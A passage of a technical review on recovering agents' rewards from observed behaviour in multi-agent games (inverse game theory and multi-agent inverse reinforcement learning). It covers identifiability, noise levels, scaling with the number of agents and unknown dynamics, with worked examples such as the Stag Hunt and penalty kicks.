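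With two equally noisy hunters, the game has three equilibria when λ is below about 0.28 and one when it is above. The concert game needs more noise to have only one equilibrium, and still has three at a λ of 1. In the first, one friend goes to the concert 88% of the time and the other 80%. In the second, they favour the film to the same degree, and in the third they choose almost at random.

Coordination games can have several equilibria because each player's response reinforces the other's. The more often player 2 hunts Stag, the more often player 1 does, and vice versa, so both response curves rise and can cross three times. In matching pennies, player 1 plays Heads more often when player 2 does, but player 2 plays Heads less often when player 1 plays it more, so one curve rises, the other falls, and they can cross only once.

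This extends to every two-player zero-sum game, however little noise there is. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the players as maximising and minimising one shared quantity,

μᵀQν + λH(μ) − λH(ν),

where Q is the matrix of player 1's payoffs and H measures the randomness (entropy) of a policy. The entropy terms give each player exactly one best reply to any policy of the other. Suppose there were two equilibria, (μ, ν) and (μ′, ν′). In a zero-sum game, players can mix and match equilibrium policies, so (μ′, ν) would be an equilibrium too. Then μ and μ′ would both be best replies to ν and must be the same, and the same reasoning applies to player 2.

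In zero-sum Markov games, Virk and colleagues count one player's bonus for randomness as the other's loss, so the game remains zero-sum at every step. Freihaut and Ramponi give each player only their own bonus. The two players' totals then no longer sum to zero over several steps, so the argument for Virk and colleagues' setup does not carry over directly.

Having several equilibria can help reward recovery, because the averaged equation holds at each of them. Two groups of hunters who have settled on different equilibria therefore supply two equations instead of one, provided the observer keeps their records separate. When λ is 0.25, the group that hunts Stag 3% of the time reveals mainly d_H, and the group that almost always hunts Stag reveals d_S. In practice, measuring the second group's odds would take a very long time, because a hunter in that group chooses Hare only about once in 160,000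 rounds. Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, predicting how new hunters will behave still requires working out which equilibrium they will reach.

### Zero-sum rewards

In a zero-sum game, both players' behaviour carries information about the same payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is enough to identify the payoffs. If player 1 has m actions and player 2 has n, comparing each action with a reference action gives m − 1 equations from player 1's odds and n − 1 from player 2's, or m + n − 2 in total.

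A payoff matrix has mn entries, so the zero-sum assumption cannot identify it alone. With ten actions each, there are 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features,

Q(a, b) = φ(a, b) · θ,

where φ(a, b) lists the features and θ their unknown weights. The equations are linear in θ. Liao and colleagues prove that the observed equilibrium determines θ if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank d, which means that d of the equations are independent. The number of features can therefore be at most m + n − 2. This is a theorem about exact policies and a known noise level. To use it with data, they estimate the two policies and then find θ by least squares.

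A penalty kick shows why the second player matters. The kicker shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right, both from the kicker's point of view. The kicker gets θ₁ for shooting left when the keeper dives right, θ₂ for shooting right when the keeper dives left, and nothing if the keeper guesses correctly. With θ₁ = 3, θ₂ = 1 and a noise of 1, the kicker shoots left 51% of the time and the keeper dives left 74% of the time. The equations are

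0.26 θ₁ − 0.74 θ₂ = 0.04 (from the kicker), and

0.51 θ₁ − 0.49 θ₂ = 1.04 (from the keeper).

Together they give 3 and 1. Someone who ignored the keeper would infer from the kicker's nearly even choices that the two sides are equally good. The kicker's strong side shows up mainly in the keeper's behaviour.

The rank condition depends on the players' behaviour as well as on the features. If the kicker's two sides are equally strong, both players choose each side half the time whatever the stakes. Both equations then reduce to θ₁ = θ₂, and the observer can't tell how high the stakes are. An analyst therefore can't certify a game as identifiable before seeing how the players act. When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues construct a confidence set meant to contain all the weights that fit. Freihaut and Ramponi take the same approach to Nash play.

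### When the noise level is unknown

All these equations use λ, which an observer rarely knows. Virk and colleagues address this for zero-sum games in which payoffs are again weighted sums of known features and both players have the same noise. Since scaling the payoffs and the noise together leaves behaviour unchanged, they fix the scale by assuming that the vector θ has length 1. They prove that the behaviour then determines both θ and λ if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank d and at least one player does not choose uniformly at random. Their estimator first finds the ratio θ/λ by least squares, then uses the assumed length to separate the two. Its errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N with N observations, provided every action has at least some minimum probability.

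The assumed length is often a convention rather than something the analyst knows. If it is ten times too large, the estimates of θ and λ are both ten times too large, but the relative weights of the features are still correct. Virk and colleagues confirmed this in simulated games with 20 actions per player and eight features, using assumed lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times the true length. The relative weights are enough to predict what the same players would do in a new game with the same features, because their noise relative to the stakes stays the same, but not what they would do if they became more careful.

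Wrongly assuming that both players are equally noisy is more dangerous. In the hunters' game with frequencies of 78% and 89%, suppose the observer knows that payoffs are symmetric but wrongly assumes that both hunters have a noise of 1. The same two equations then give a d_S of 0.44 and a d_H of −7.9. The observer would conclude that a hunter whose partner is after hares strongly prefers to hunt stags, when in fact the hunter prefers hares. Rescaling the payoffs cannot fix this, because the error affects only one of the equations. Estimating a separate noise level for each hunter would leave four unknowns and only two equations.

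### Several environments

A second environment can determine V, the part of the reward equation that one environment leaves undetermined. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations with the same reward but two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, are enough to recover a single noisy agent's reward up to a constant.

Suppose an agent stands in a hall and chooses between two rooms, where it then stays forever. Let d₀ be the difference between the immediate rewards for going left and going right, and d the difference between the rewards per step in the two rooms. With a noise of 1, the log odds of going left are

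d₀ + γd/(1 − γ).

An impatient agent with γ = 0.5 goes left 32% of the time, which gives d₀ + d = −0.75. A patient agent with the same rewards and γ = 0.9 goes left 78% of the time, which gives d₀ + 9d = 1.25, so d = 0.25 and d₀ = −1. The left-hand room has higher rewards, but going left gives a lower immediate reward than going right. An analyst who saw only the impatient agent and assumed it cared only about the present would attribute the whole −0.75 to immediate rewards and expect the patient agent to go left 32% of the time too.

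In general, each environment has its own unknown value function, V₁ or V₂. Both must yield the same reward, so for every state and action

λ log μ₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = λ log μ₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′).

These are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward shifts both value functions without changing behaviour, so the equations cannot determine all 2|S| values. Freihaut and Ramponi cite Rolland and colleagues (2022) for the result that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

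Although the two agents in the hall example reveal d₀ and d, the example fails this test because the rank is 4 and the test requires 5. Adding 10 to both immediate rewards in the hall changes no choice, because every agent collects one of them exactly once.

When the analyst has to estimate the dynamics, the estimated matrix may also satisfy the condition even though the true matrix does not. Freihaut and Ramponi restate a result of Rolland and colleagues showing that the true matrix satisfies the condition if the estimated matrix satisfies it by a margin that is large compared with the estimation error.

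Changing the environment is a harder experiment to interpret in a game than with a single agent. If a warehouse manager widens an aisle, each robot's dynamics change, but its partners will also change their behaviour. Each robot's reward is then averaged over different partner behaviour, so the averaged reward can no longer be treated as the same quantity in both environments. The single-agent result still holds if the partners keep their policies, as scripted robots would, or if the reward's form makes the partners' behaviour irrelevant.

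### Rewards that separate

One such form is a reward that splits into a term for each player's action:

R(s, a, b) = R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b).

For example, two factories may each earn money from their own production and suffer from the other's smoke. When player 1's reward is averaged over the neighbour's mix of actions, the smoke term is the same for all of player 1's actions. In a one-shot game, multiplying the log odds of two actions by λ therefore gives the exact difference between their rewards, and this difference stays correct when the neighbour changes its behaviour. Player 1's choices give no information about the smoke term because they don't affect it.

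The hunters' rewards are not separable, because Stag's advantage over Hare is 3 when the partner hunts stag and −1 when the partner hunts hare. Separability would require the advantage to be the same in both cases. In a separable one-shot game, neither player needs to think about the other. Assuming separability therefore makes rewards identifiable by excluding most of what makes the hunters' game strategic, although players may still affect each other through the dynamics when there are several states.

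For Markov games with separable rewards, Freihaut and Ramponi consider two environments in which player 2 follows the same policy. When they equate the two expressions for the reward, the smoke term cancels, leaving the single-agent condition of rank 2|S| − 1. Their conclusion that R_A is identifiable is slightly too strong, because the smoke term returns when one uses V to calculate R_A. An observer cannot distinguish a site where production earns 5 and smoke costs 5 on average from one where production earns nothing and the air is clean. The observer can recover the differences between player 1's own actions at each site, and the average total reward up to a constant, but not R_A and R_B separately.

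### Several partners

Observing the same agent with different partners is usually the most direct way to undo the averaging. In a one-shot game, each partner's mix weights the payoffs differently. If player 2 has |B| actions, |B| partners are enough to recover every difference between player 1's payoffs, provided that none of their mixes is a weighted combination of the others. The agent must also have adapted to each partner's actual mix, as the equation assumes.

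Estimates are much more stable when a player's partners behave very differently from one another. Suppose player 1, with a noise of 2, also plays with a hunter who chooses Stag only 20% of the time. Player 1 will then choose Stag 47.5% of the time, and the second equation is 0.2 d_S − 0.8 d_H = −0.2. The table compares this evidence with that from the symmetric pair.

| Evidence | Player 1's frequency beside the first partner | Estimated d_S | Estimated d_H |
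|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunters, assuming equal payoffs | 0.78 (correct) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Both hunters, assuming equal payoffs | 0.80 (misread) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Player 1 with two partners | 0.78 (correct) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Player 1 with two partners | 0.80 (misread) | 3.2 | 1.1 |

The misreading that quadrupled the estimate of d_H now raises it by less than 10%. The observer also no longer needs to assume that the hunters have equal payoffs.

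Choosing partners helps even if player 1 never makes a mistake. A perfectly rational hunter switches from Hare to Stag when the partner's probability of choosing Stag rises above d_H/(d_S + d_H), which is 25% here. An observer who can choose the partners can find this point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten partners narrow the interval to about a tenth of a percentage point. The switching point reveals that d_S is three times d_H, but not the size of either. Amin and Singh's argument for observing one agent in new environments also relies on choosing informative experiments.

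With several states, changing the partner also changes the dynamics of player 1's induced problem. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest that changing the partner can be easier than changing the environment, and they adapt the rank condition to this case. If two partners induce different dynamics but the same averaged reward, an observer can recover that reward up to a constant exactly when the corresponding matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Requiring the same averaged reward is restrictive. The requirement holds when partners affect only the dynamics, for example when they block a corridor but do not change what player 1 gets for reaching the other end. It fails for the hunters, because Stag is worth 2.67 on average beside the first partner and 0.6 beside the second.

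Behaviour with two different partners cannot identify a separable reward up to a single constant, although Freihaut and Ramponi also claim that it can, because some bonuses that depend on the partner's action leave behaviour unchanged with both partners. Suppose that in every state one partner hunts Stag half the time and another does so a quarter of the time. Suppose also that player 1 gets an extra 3 whenever the partner hunts Stag and loses 1 whenever the partner hunts Hare. On average, this bonus is worth 1 with the first partner and 0 with the second. It is therefore equivalent to a constant with each partner and never changes player 1's behaviour, although it is not a constant. Such a bonus exists for any two partners whose action probabilities differ in every state.

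So neither of the paper's two rank conditions can be met. The condition in the main text requires a rank of 2|S|(|B| + 1) − 1, which is more than the number of columns in the matrix. The one in the appendix requires a rank of |S|(|B| + 1) − 1, which allows for one free constant but not for the bonus. For the hunters, a third partner whose mix varied from state to state would generally reveal the bonus, because player 1 would then favour the states where that partner hunts Stag more often.

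An observer who takes part in the game can create the variety, as the leader studied by Bergerault and colleagues does. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, apply a similar idea to a participant whose main aim is to do well. In their example, a vehicle meets a pedestrian at an intersection and must infer where the pedestrian wants to go while pursuing its own goal, which is neither identical nor opposed to the pedestrian's. An inner loop fits the pedestrian's reward to the latest interactions by maximum likelihood. An outer loop then changes the vehicle's policy to increase its reward, and the new policy generates new interactions.

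Mao and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges at a rate of 1/√K after K rounds of the outer loop. In four experiments, it performed about as well as methods that had additional information. But convergence does not imply that the inferred reward is the pedestrian's true one. The vehicle changes its behaviour to increase its own reward, and this may not produce the encounters that best distinguish between possible rewards for the pedestrian. Each inner loop also fits only the most recent interactions, so earlier ones affect the estimate only through its starting point. In the hunters' game, this would amount to solving the second partner's equation after discarding the first partner's. Fitting the interactions from all the vehicle's past policies together would be equivalent to keeping both equations.

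## How difficulty grows with the number of agents

Two different partners were enough to reveal both payoff differences in the hunters' game. If ten agents have five actions each, the same approach needs 1,953,125 different partner mixes, one for every combination of the other nine agents' actions. Extra agents increase the number of unknown rewards, the number of samples needed and the amount of computation. An assumption that reduces one of these may not reduce the others.

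### Unknown rewards

An agent's reward can depend on the joint action, so with N agents and five actions each, the reward has 5ᴺ entries per state. The agent's policy has only four free parameters per state, regardless of N.

| Agents | Joint actions per state | Rewards of all agents per state | Free numbers in all policies per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 8 |
| 4 | 625 | 2,500 | 16 |
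| 10 | 9,765,625 | 97,656,250 | 40 |

In a one-shot game, bonuses that depend only on the other agents' actions don't affect an agent's choice. With ten agents, ignoring these bonuses removes 1,953,125 of each agent's unknowns and leaves 7,812,500 payoff differences, each of which could affect how the agent responds to some behaviour of the others. Noisy play gives four equations about these differences. A pure Nash equilibrium gives four inequalities, which involve only the five rewards the agent could get while the other nine keep to their equilibrium actions.

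### Samples

Freihaut and Ramponi calculate how many samples are enough to estimate the feasible reward set. They assume the analyst has a simulator that returns a next state for any state and joint action the analyst chooses. Someone who studies ten real drivers has no such simulator, because nobody can make nine of them brake while the tenth accelerates.

For n agents in a pure Nash equilibrium, the number of samples is of order

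γ² R_max² |S| Πᵢ|Aⁱ| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

apart from constants and logarithms. The factors have the following origins:

- |S| Πᵢ|Aⁱ| is the number of states times the number of joint actions. The analyst samples every combination equally often.
- ε is the Nash gap the analyst will tolerate. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so halving ε takes four times as many.
- R_max is the largest possible reward, which sets the scale for ε.
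- (1 − γ)⁴ reflects how far ahead the agents look. A state's value can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ), so a small error in the dynamics can cause an error of that order in the reward. Errors in the reward then add up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The number of samples grows with the square of the combined effect.
- γ² appears because the dynamics matter only through future rewards. If γ is zero, the analyst doesn't need to know them.

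Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 2 million samples for two agents, 51 million for four and 790 billion for ten. These figures assume ten states, five actions per agent, rewards of at most 1, a γ of 0.9 and a tolerated gap of 1.

Nearly all these samples are used to learn the dynamics. In a pure equilibrium, an agent always takes the same action in a given state, so the analyst needs to see it there only once. Freihaut and Ramponi's proof adds only n|S| samples for learning the agents' actions, or 100 in the ten-agent example. An analyst who already knows the dynamics, as in a board game, avoids the exponential term.

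Even with unknown dynamics, an analyst who only wants to describe the feasible set can skip every joint action in which two or more agents deviate from the equilibrium. With ten agents, that leaves 41 joint actions per state: the equilibrium itself and four deviations for each agent. Sampling only these would reduce the number of samples given by the same formula from 790 billion to about 3.3 million. The other joint actions matter when someone trains new agents on a recovered reward.

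The formula is an upper bound on the number of samples needed, and the 41 joint actions suggest that far fewer may be enough for some purposes. The lower bound that Freihaut and Ramponi cite, from Metelli and colleagues (2023), concerns a single agent. Freihaut and Ramponi defend the exponential growth with a result of Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2023) on learning equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, where the number of samples also depends on |A||B| if the learner can't use the rewards while sampling. But that learner doesn't know which joint actions will matter, whereas an analyst who has observed an equilibrium does.

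The bound may also understate the effect of the number of states. The proof uses an inequality that holds for one fixed value function, but the guarantee covers every reward in the feasible set, which involves many value functions at once. Covering them all could add another factor of up to |S|, though the growth with the number of agents would stay the same.

For noisy play, Freihaut and Ramponi prove a bound for two players,

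γ² R_max² |S||A||B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ_min⁴),

where Δ_min is the smallest probability with which either player takes any action. They remark that a version for n players would grow exponentially with n. The number of joint actions may not be the only cause. Their expression for R(s, a, b) divides by the probability that player 2 takes action b. With ten agents, the divisor becomes the probability of a particular combination of nine actions, which is about one in two million even if everyone chooses evenly.

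An analyst who wants only the reward averaged over the opponents avoids this division. The analyst can learn the dynamics of one agent's induced problem by sampling the other agents' actions from their observed policies and recording the state that follows each of the agent's own actions. The number of samples then doesn't depend on how many combinations of actions the others have. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound for estimating these dynamics, of order |S||A||B|/ε², contains |B| because it controls the error for every action of player 2 separately.

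### Computation

*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) studies the computation on its own, for one-shot games in which the analyst knows a correlated equilibrium exactly. For each agent, the equilibrium gives one inequality for every pair of an action the signal might recommend and an alternative action, so ten agents with five actions each give only 200 inequalities. Written out in full, though, each inequality may contain almost four million unknown payoffs.

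Many games have a structure that makes the inequalities much shorter. In a succinct game, a small number of parameters determines all the payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers write an agent's payoff as the sum of the values of the outcomes that a joint action triggers,

uᵢ(a) = Σ_o vᵢ(o), over all outcomes o that a triggers for agent i.

Suppose ten drivers each choose one of five roads and care only about which road they are on and how many cars are on it. Each driver then has 50 unknown values, one for each outcome such as "I am on the bridge with two other cars", instead of one for each of the 9,765,625 combinations of road choices.

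To write an inequality in terms of these values, the analyst needs the probability of each outcome for each choice the driver could make. If the other nine drivers are each equally likely to take any of the roads, the probability that exactly two of them take the bridge is 36 × 0.2² × 0.8⁷, or about 30%. When the drivers have different habits, a computer can find this probability by adding the drivers one at a time, without listing two million combinations.

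Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that if a computer can find such probabilities in polynomial time, it can also find payoffs that explain the equilibrium in polynomial time, by solving a linear program. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The equilibrium must also have a short description, since a list of probabilities for 9.8 million joint actions would be too long. Under these conditions, explaining a Nash equilibrium can be easier than computing one.

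Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude payoffs of zero by requiring each agent's parameters to sum to 1, but constant payoffs can still satisfy every inequality. They suggest avoiding constant payoffs in games where agents interact only with their neighbours by choosing the non-negative parameters with the highest entropy. But this would select the constant payoffs, because entropy is highest when the parameters are equal.

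An analyst can at least measure how much ambiguity remains. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) shows that when the game and the observed equilibria have compact descriptions, efficient algorithms can compute the diameter of the set of consistent games (the distance between the two that differ most) and test whether the set has a given linear property. Without a compact description, the number of variables needed just to write down the payoffs grows exponentially with the number of players.

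#### When the structure is unknown

The analyst may not know which drivers affect one another. Kuleshov and Schrijvers consider an analyst who observes several games among the same players and has a list of candidate structures for each game. The analyst must choose one structure per game and find a single set of parameters that explains all the equilibria. They prove that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

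With a single game and a short list of candidates, the analyst could solve one linear program for each candidate. Several games are harder because the same parameters must fit all of them, so the analyst cannot choose each game's candidate separately. Twenty games with two candidates each give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

This result describes the worst case of one formulation, and other formulations can be easier. *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (2017) covers games in which a player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, and each player interacts with few others. An earlier approach looked for the game that separates equilibrium behaviour from other behaviour by the widest margin, which is NP-hard even when the network of interactions is a tree (a network without loops). The 2017 paper's algorithm instead applies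 a version of logistic regression to noisy observations, and it runs in polynomial time.

Noise in the players' choices can also make computation easier. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) studies a leader who learns a follower's payoffs, as Bergerault and colleagues do. Similar problems are intractable when players are perfectly rational, but the paper gives a provably efficient method for followers who make mistakes. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, the method avoids exponential growth in either player's number of actions. The result doesn't show that noise removes exponential growth in the number of agents.

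Other methods restrict the payoffs or assume more information. Freihaut and Ramponi note that Goktas and colleagues (2024), who also use parameterised payoffs, simplify the problem by assuming access to samples from the reward function. Recordings of behaviour don't normally include such samples. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (2025) addresses general games with many players. It selects a central point in the set of parameters that fit, so that the choice is robust to the observed behaviour. The number of constraints makes this point hard to compute.

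### Assumptions that limit the growth

Assuming that ten agents share one reward function reduces the number of unknowns per state from 97.7 million to 9.8 million. The number remains large because the shared reward can still depend on every agent's action. The assumption also rules out any conflict of interest between the agents.

Assumptions about how the other agents affect a payoff help far more. The table gives the number of unknown payoffs for one agent with five actions in a one-shot game. The last column gives how many sufficiently different partner mixes would reveal every payoff difference if the agent is noisy and the analyst knows its noise parameter.

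| What an agent's payoff depends on | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents | Partner mixes needed with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole joint action | 25 | 625 | 9,765,625 | 1,953,125 |
| Its own action and how many others choose each action | 25 | 175 | 3,575 | 715 |
| A sum of separate payoffs, one for each other agent | 25 | 75 | 225 | 37 |
| Its own action and those of at most two neighbours | 25 | 125 | 125 | 25 |

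The other agents are exchangeable if an agent's reward depends only on how many of them choose each action. A driver, for example, cares how many cars are on the bridge but not which ones. This assumption would be wrong for a hunter who trusts only his brother. Even when it holds, the number of unknowns grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of agents if there are five actions.

A sum of separate payoffs can't represent a task that needs several partners at once. Suppose a stag is worth 3 to a hunter if two particular partners both join in, and nothing otherwise. The first partner then adds 3 if the second joins in and 0 if the second stays away. In a sum, the first partner would have to add the same amount in both cases.

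Limiting the interaction to neighbours keeps the number of unknowns constant as the group grows, but the analyst must know who the neighbours are. If the analyst omits an agent who matters, the inferred payoffs absorb that agent's average effect and become wrong when the agent changes its behaviour. In a Markov game, the dynamics must be local too, since a driver three streets away may not affect someone's immediate reward but may still cause the traffic jam that person meets ten minutes later.

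#### Mean-field models

A mean-field model assumes that agents are exchangeable and the population is infinitely large. An agent's reward R(s, a, m) then depends on its own state s, its own action a, and the distribution m of the population over states or actions. One agent can't shift m, so each agent faces a single-agent problem in which m is part of the environment, and the number of agents no longer appears. This approximation is reasonable for a city's commuters but less so for a group of ten drivers, where each is a tenth of the traffic and can shift m.

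The model makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove the ambiguity. If 60% of commuters take the bridge every morning, an analyst can infer from their behaviour how attractive the bridge is at that level of traffic, but not how they would respond if only 30% took it. To predict that, the analyst needs observations of differently distributed populations or an assumption about how the reward depends on m.

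Mean-field models also usually assume that the agents are alike. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) give this as their reason for not using mean-field reinforcement learning, since they want to handle groups with different kinds of agents. Pooling data from such groups can be misleading. If half the commuters take the bridge 90% of the time and the other half take it 10% of the time, the pooled data look like those of a population with no preference. When agents are alike, pooling is a great advantage because every agent's behaviour is evidence about the same reward.

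### Experiments with up to 16 agents

Jeon and colleagues' method, MA-DAAC, keeps the adversarial training of Yu and colleagues' MA-AIRL but changes the reinforcement learning inside it. MA-DAAC reuses old simulated runs instead of discarding them after each update. All the agents share one critic, which learns how much weight to give the other agents when it evaluates each one.

These changes make training more efficient. MA-DAAC's parameter count grows linearly with the number of agents, and it converged at a similar speed with 8, 12 and 16 agents, while the older methods converged more slowly as agents were added. The older methods' parameter count should grow roughly quadratically, since each of N critics takes inputs from N agents, although Jeon and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. The number of joint actions and observations the critics have to handle does grow exponentially.

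The larger tests used a simulated game called Rover Tower, in which half the agents are rovers and half are stationary towers. Each tower is given a destination and has to direct its rover there by sending messages. Jeon and colleagues learned rewards from 50, 100 or 200 demonstrated episodes of 25 steps each, trained new agents on these rewards and measured their performance under the true rewards. The table gives the new agents' average scores, rescaled so that 0% is the score of agents that act at random and 100% is that of the demonstrators.

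| Method | What the learned reward depends on | Demonstrations | 8 agents | 12 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-DAAC | Own observations and action | 50 | 82% | 70% | 64% |
| MA-DAAC | Own observations and action | 200 | 86% | 94% | 87% |
| MA-AIRL | Own observations and action | 50 | 60% | 56% | 46% |
| MA-AIRL | Own observations and action | 200 | 74% | 79% | 70% |
| MA-DAAC | All agents' observations | 50 | 33% | 3% | 5% |
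| MA-DAAC | All agents' observations | 200 | 61% | 10% | 7% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that performance after retraining falls as the number of agents rises. Their scores support this for 50 demonstrations, but with 200, the rewards that depend on an agent's own observations and action worked about as well for 16 agents as for 8. Quadrupling the data was enough to offset doubling the number of agents, which is much slower than exponential growth.

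The design of the game probably explains much of this. Each rover needs to respond only to its own tower, so adding agents mainly adds pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewards can still be recovered as the number of agents grows when interaction is sparse, but weak evidence about games in which every agent affects all the others.

When the learned reward could depend on all agents' observations, performance collapsed as the number of agents rose from 8 to 12. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the greater variance in training a discriminator with so many inputs. These rewards also ignored the agents' actions, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, although they found that including the actions made the results slightly worse.

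The same weakness appeared with just three agents, in a game where they have to cover three landmarks. With 200 demonstrations and a reward based on all agents' observations, the policies that MA-AIRL trained alongside the reward scored −78, close to the demonstrators' −77. New agents trained on the finished reward scored −209, worse than moving at random (−179). New agents trained on a reward based on each agent's own observations and action scored −71. Successful imitation during training is therefore poor evidence that the reward is good.

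Rewards that use only local information also have a drawback. Jeon and colleagues illustrate it with a speaker who sees the colour of a target and has to tell a listener where to go. The speaker's action is its message, and its observation stays the same throughout the episode, so a reward that depends only on that observation is the same for correct and wrong messages. Including the action solves this problem, but in single-agent work, the rewards that still worked when the environment changed were those that ignored actions. Jeon and colleagues leave the search for rewards that are both scalable and robust to future work.

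All these scores measure returns, the total true reward that the retrained agents collect. They don't measure how far the learned rewards are from the true ones, so we can't tell from them how reward errors grow with the number of agents. Jeon and colleagues checked the correlation between learned and true rewards, but couldn't reproduce the values Yu and colleagues reported, possibly because of differences in implementation. They also found that agents could match the demonstrators' scores after training on rewards that correlated only weakly with the true ones.

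## How the environment affects recovery

Jeon and colleagues varied the number of agents, but each of their episodes lasted 25 steps and they always had a simulator. Recovering rewards can be hard even with only two agents if the agents plan far ahead, or if the analyst doesn't know how the environment responds to their actions or can't see everything they do.

### Long horizons

To infer an agent's rewards from its choices, an analyst has to predict what each choice leads to, and small errors in these predictions add up. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 per step while its aisle is clear, and a clear aisle stays clear at the next step with probability 0.99. An analyst who thinks aisles never become blocked will value a clear aisle at 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1/(1 − 0.99γ), where γ is the discount factor. The estimate is 10 instead of about 9.2 when γ is 0.9, but 100 instead of about 50 when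 γ is 0.99, so the same 1% error in the dynamics doubles the estimate.

Freihaut and Ramponi use a general version of this argument to bound the Nash gap. They add up the errors over all states and joint actions, weighting each error by how often the agents reach that state and take that joint action. The bound includes this sum twice, once with the frequencies from runs in which everyone follows the recovered policies and once with those from runs in which one agent deviates.

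Their bound on the number of samples is proportional to γ²/(1 − γ)⁴, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000. With two agents, five actions each and ten states, the bound rises from about 2 million samples to 24.5 billion. Much of this increase comes from holding the tolerated Nash gap at 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible total reward when γ is 0.9 but only a hundredth when γ is 0.99. If the tolerance stays at a tenth of that reward, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 245 million. These are upper bounds, so the true requirement may grow more slowly.

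Errors also accumulate in interactions with a fixed end. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies situations such as three cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, where a driver's priorities may change from moment to moment. The method recovers costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, starting from the last step and working backwards, because each action also depends on the costs of later steps. If the analyst overestimates how much a driver minds being close to another car at the end, that cost will seem to explain too much of the driver's earlier braking, and the estimates for earlier steps will be too low.

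Ren and Kamgarpour prove that if the estimated policies are accurate to within ε at each step with probability 1 − δ, the error in the costs of step t is proportional to ε with probability at least (1 − δ)^(T − t + 1), where T is the number of steps. With 20 steps and a δ of 0.05, the guaranteed probability falls from 95% for the last step to 36% for the first. Raising it to 95% for the first step takes only about twice as many demonstrations, because the number required grows with log(1/δ). The constant of proportionality is a greater concern, because the theorem doesn't give its size and it can grow each time an error passes back a step.

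The theorem measures the error relative to the costs the method would choose if it knew the policies exactly, which may not be the true costs. In a simulation of the junction, trajectories regenerated from the recovered costs had an average state error of 0.07 when the method knew the exact policies, 0.10 with 100 demonstrations and 0.47 with 20.

### Unknown dynamics

If the analyst has the wrong model of the dynamics, more demonstrations will not correct the inferred rewards. Suppose a driver whose choices have a noise level of 1 takes a shortcut three-quarters of the time. The log odds of taking it, 1.1, equal its expected benefit. If the shortcut is open half the time and has no benefit when closed, its benefit when open must be 2.2. An analyst who believes it is open 90% of the time will infer a benefit of 1.2.

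The mistake is easy to miss, because the wrong benefit and the wrong model together still predict that the driver takes the shortcut three-quarters of the time. The error shows only when something changes, such as the council keeping the shortcut always open and everyone knowing it. The driver will then take it 90% of the time, but the analyst will predict 77%.

Methods differ in what the analyst must know or have. Several methods for traffic and robotics require equations of motion. They include two by Ren and Kamgarpour and the ones in *Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) and *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021). This requirement is reasonable for a car, whose response to steering is well understood, but much less so for a mouse.

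| Method | What the analyst needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Muench and colleagues; Peters and colleagues; Ren and Kamgarpour | Equations for how the state changes | Errors in the equations distort the rewards |
| Uniform sampling, as in the bound of Freihaut and Ramponi | A simulator that can start from any state and joint action | Such simulators rarely exist for people or animals |
| MA-AIRL; MAMQL | An environment in which to run new policies | Trying out unfinished policies can be slow or dangerous |
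| MA-UITD, by Zhang and colleagues | Recorded states and actions | Recordings don't show what would follow actions that nobody took |

Even a correct model may describe only the original environment. For example, an analyst might infer drivers' costs from one type of car and then use them to control another. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) bounds how much this changes the agents' true costs. The recovered costs don't have to be the true ones, because both sets lead to the same equilibrium under the original dynamics. In these games, a slight change in the dynamics changes each equilibrium only slightly, so the two remain close.

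A reward that merely fits the demonstrations can therefore still be useful in similar environments. But this argument depends on the equilibrium changing smoothly with the dynamics. In a game like the Stag Hunt, a small change can make an equilibrium disappear, and the players then jump to a different one.

Ren and Kamgarpour's bound is proportional to ε, the largest error in the costs or the dynamics, but its constant grows exponentially with the square of the horizon. With three agents and 20 steps, one factor in their bound on the policy error is 3⁴⁰⁰, a number with 191 digits. The theorem shows that the effect of these errors vanishes as they shrink to zero, but it gives no useful estimate of the effect's size.

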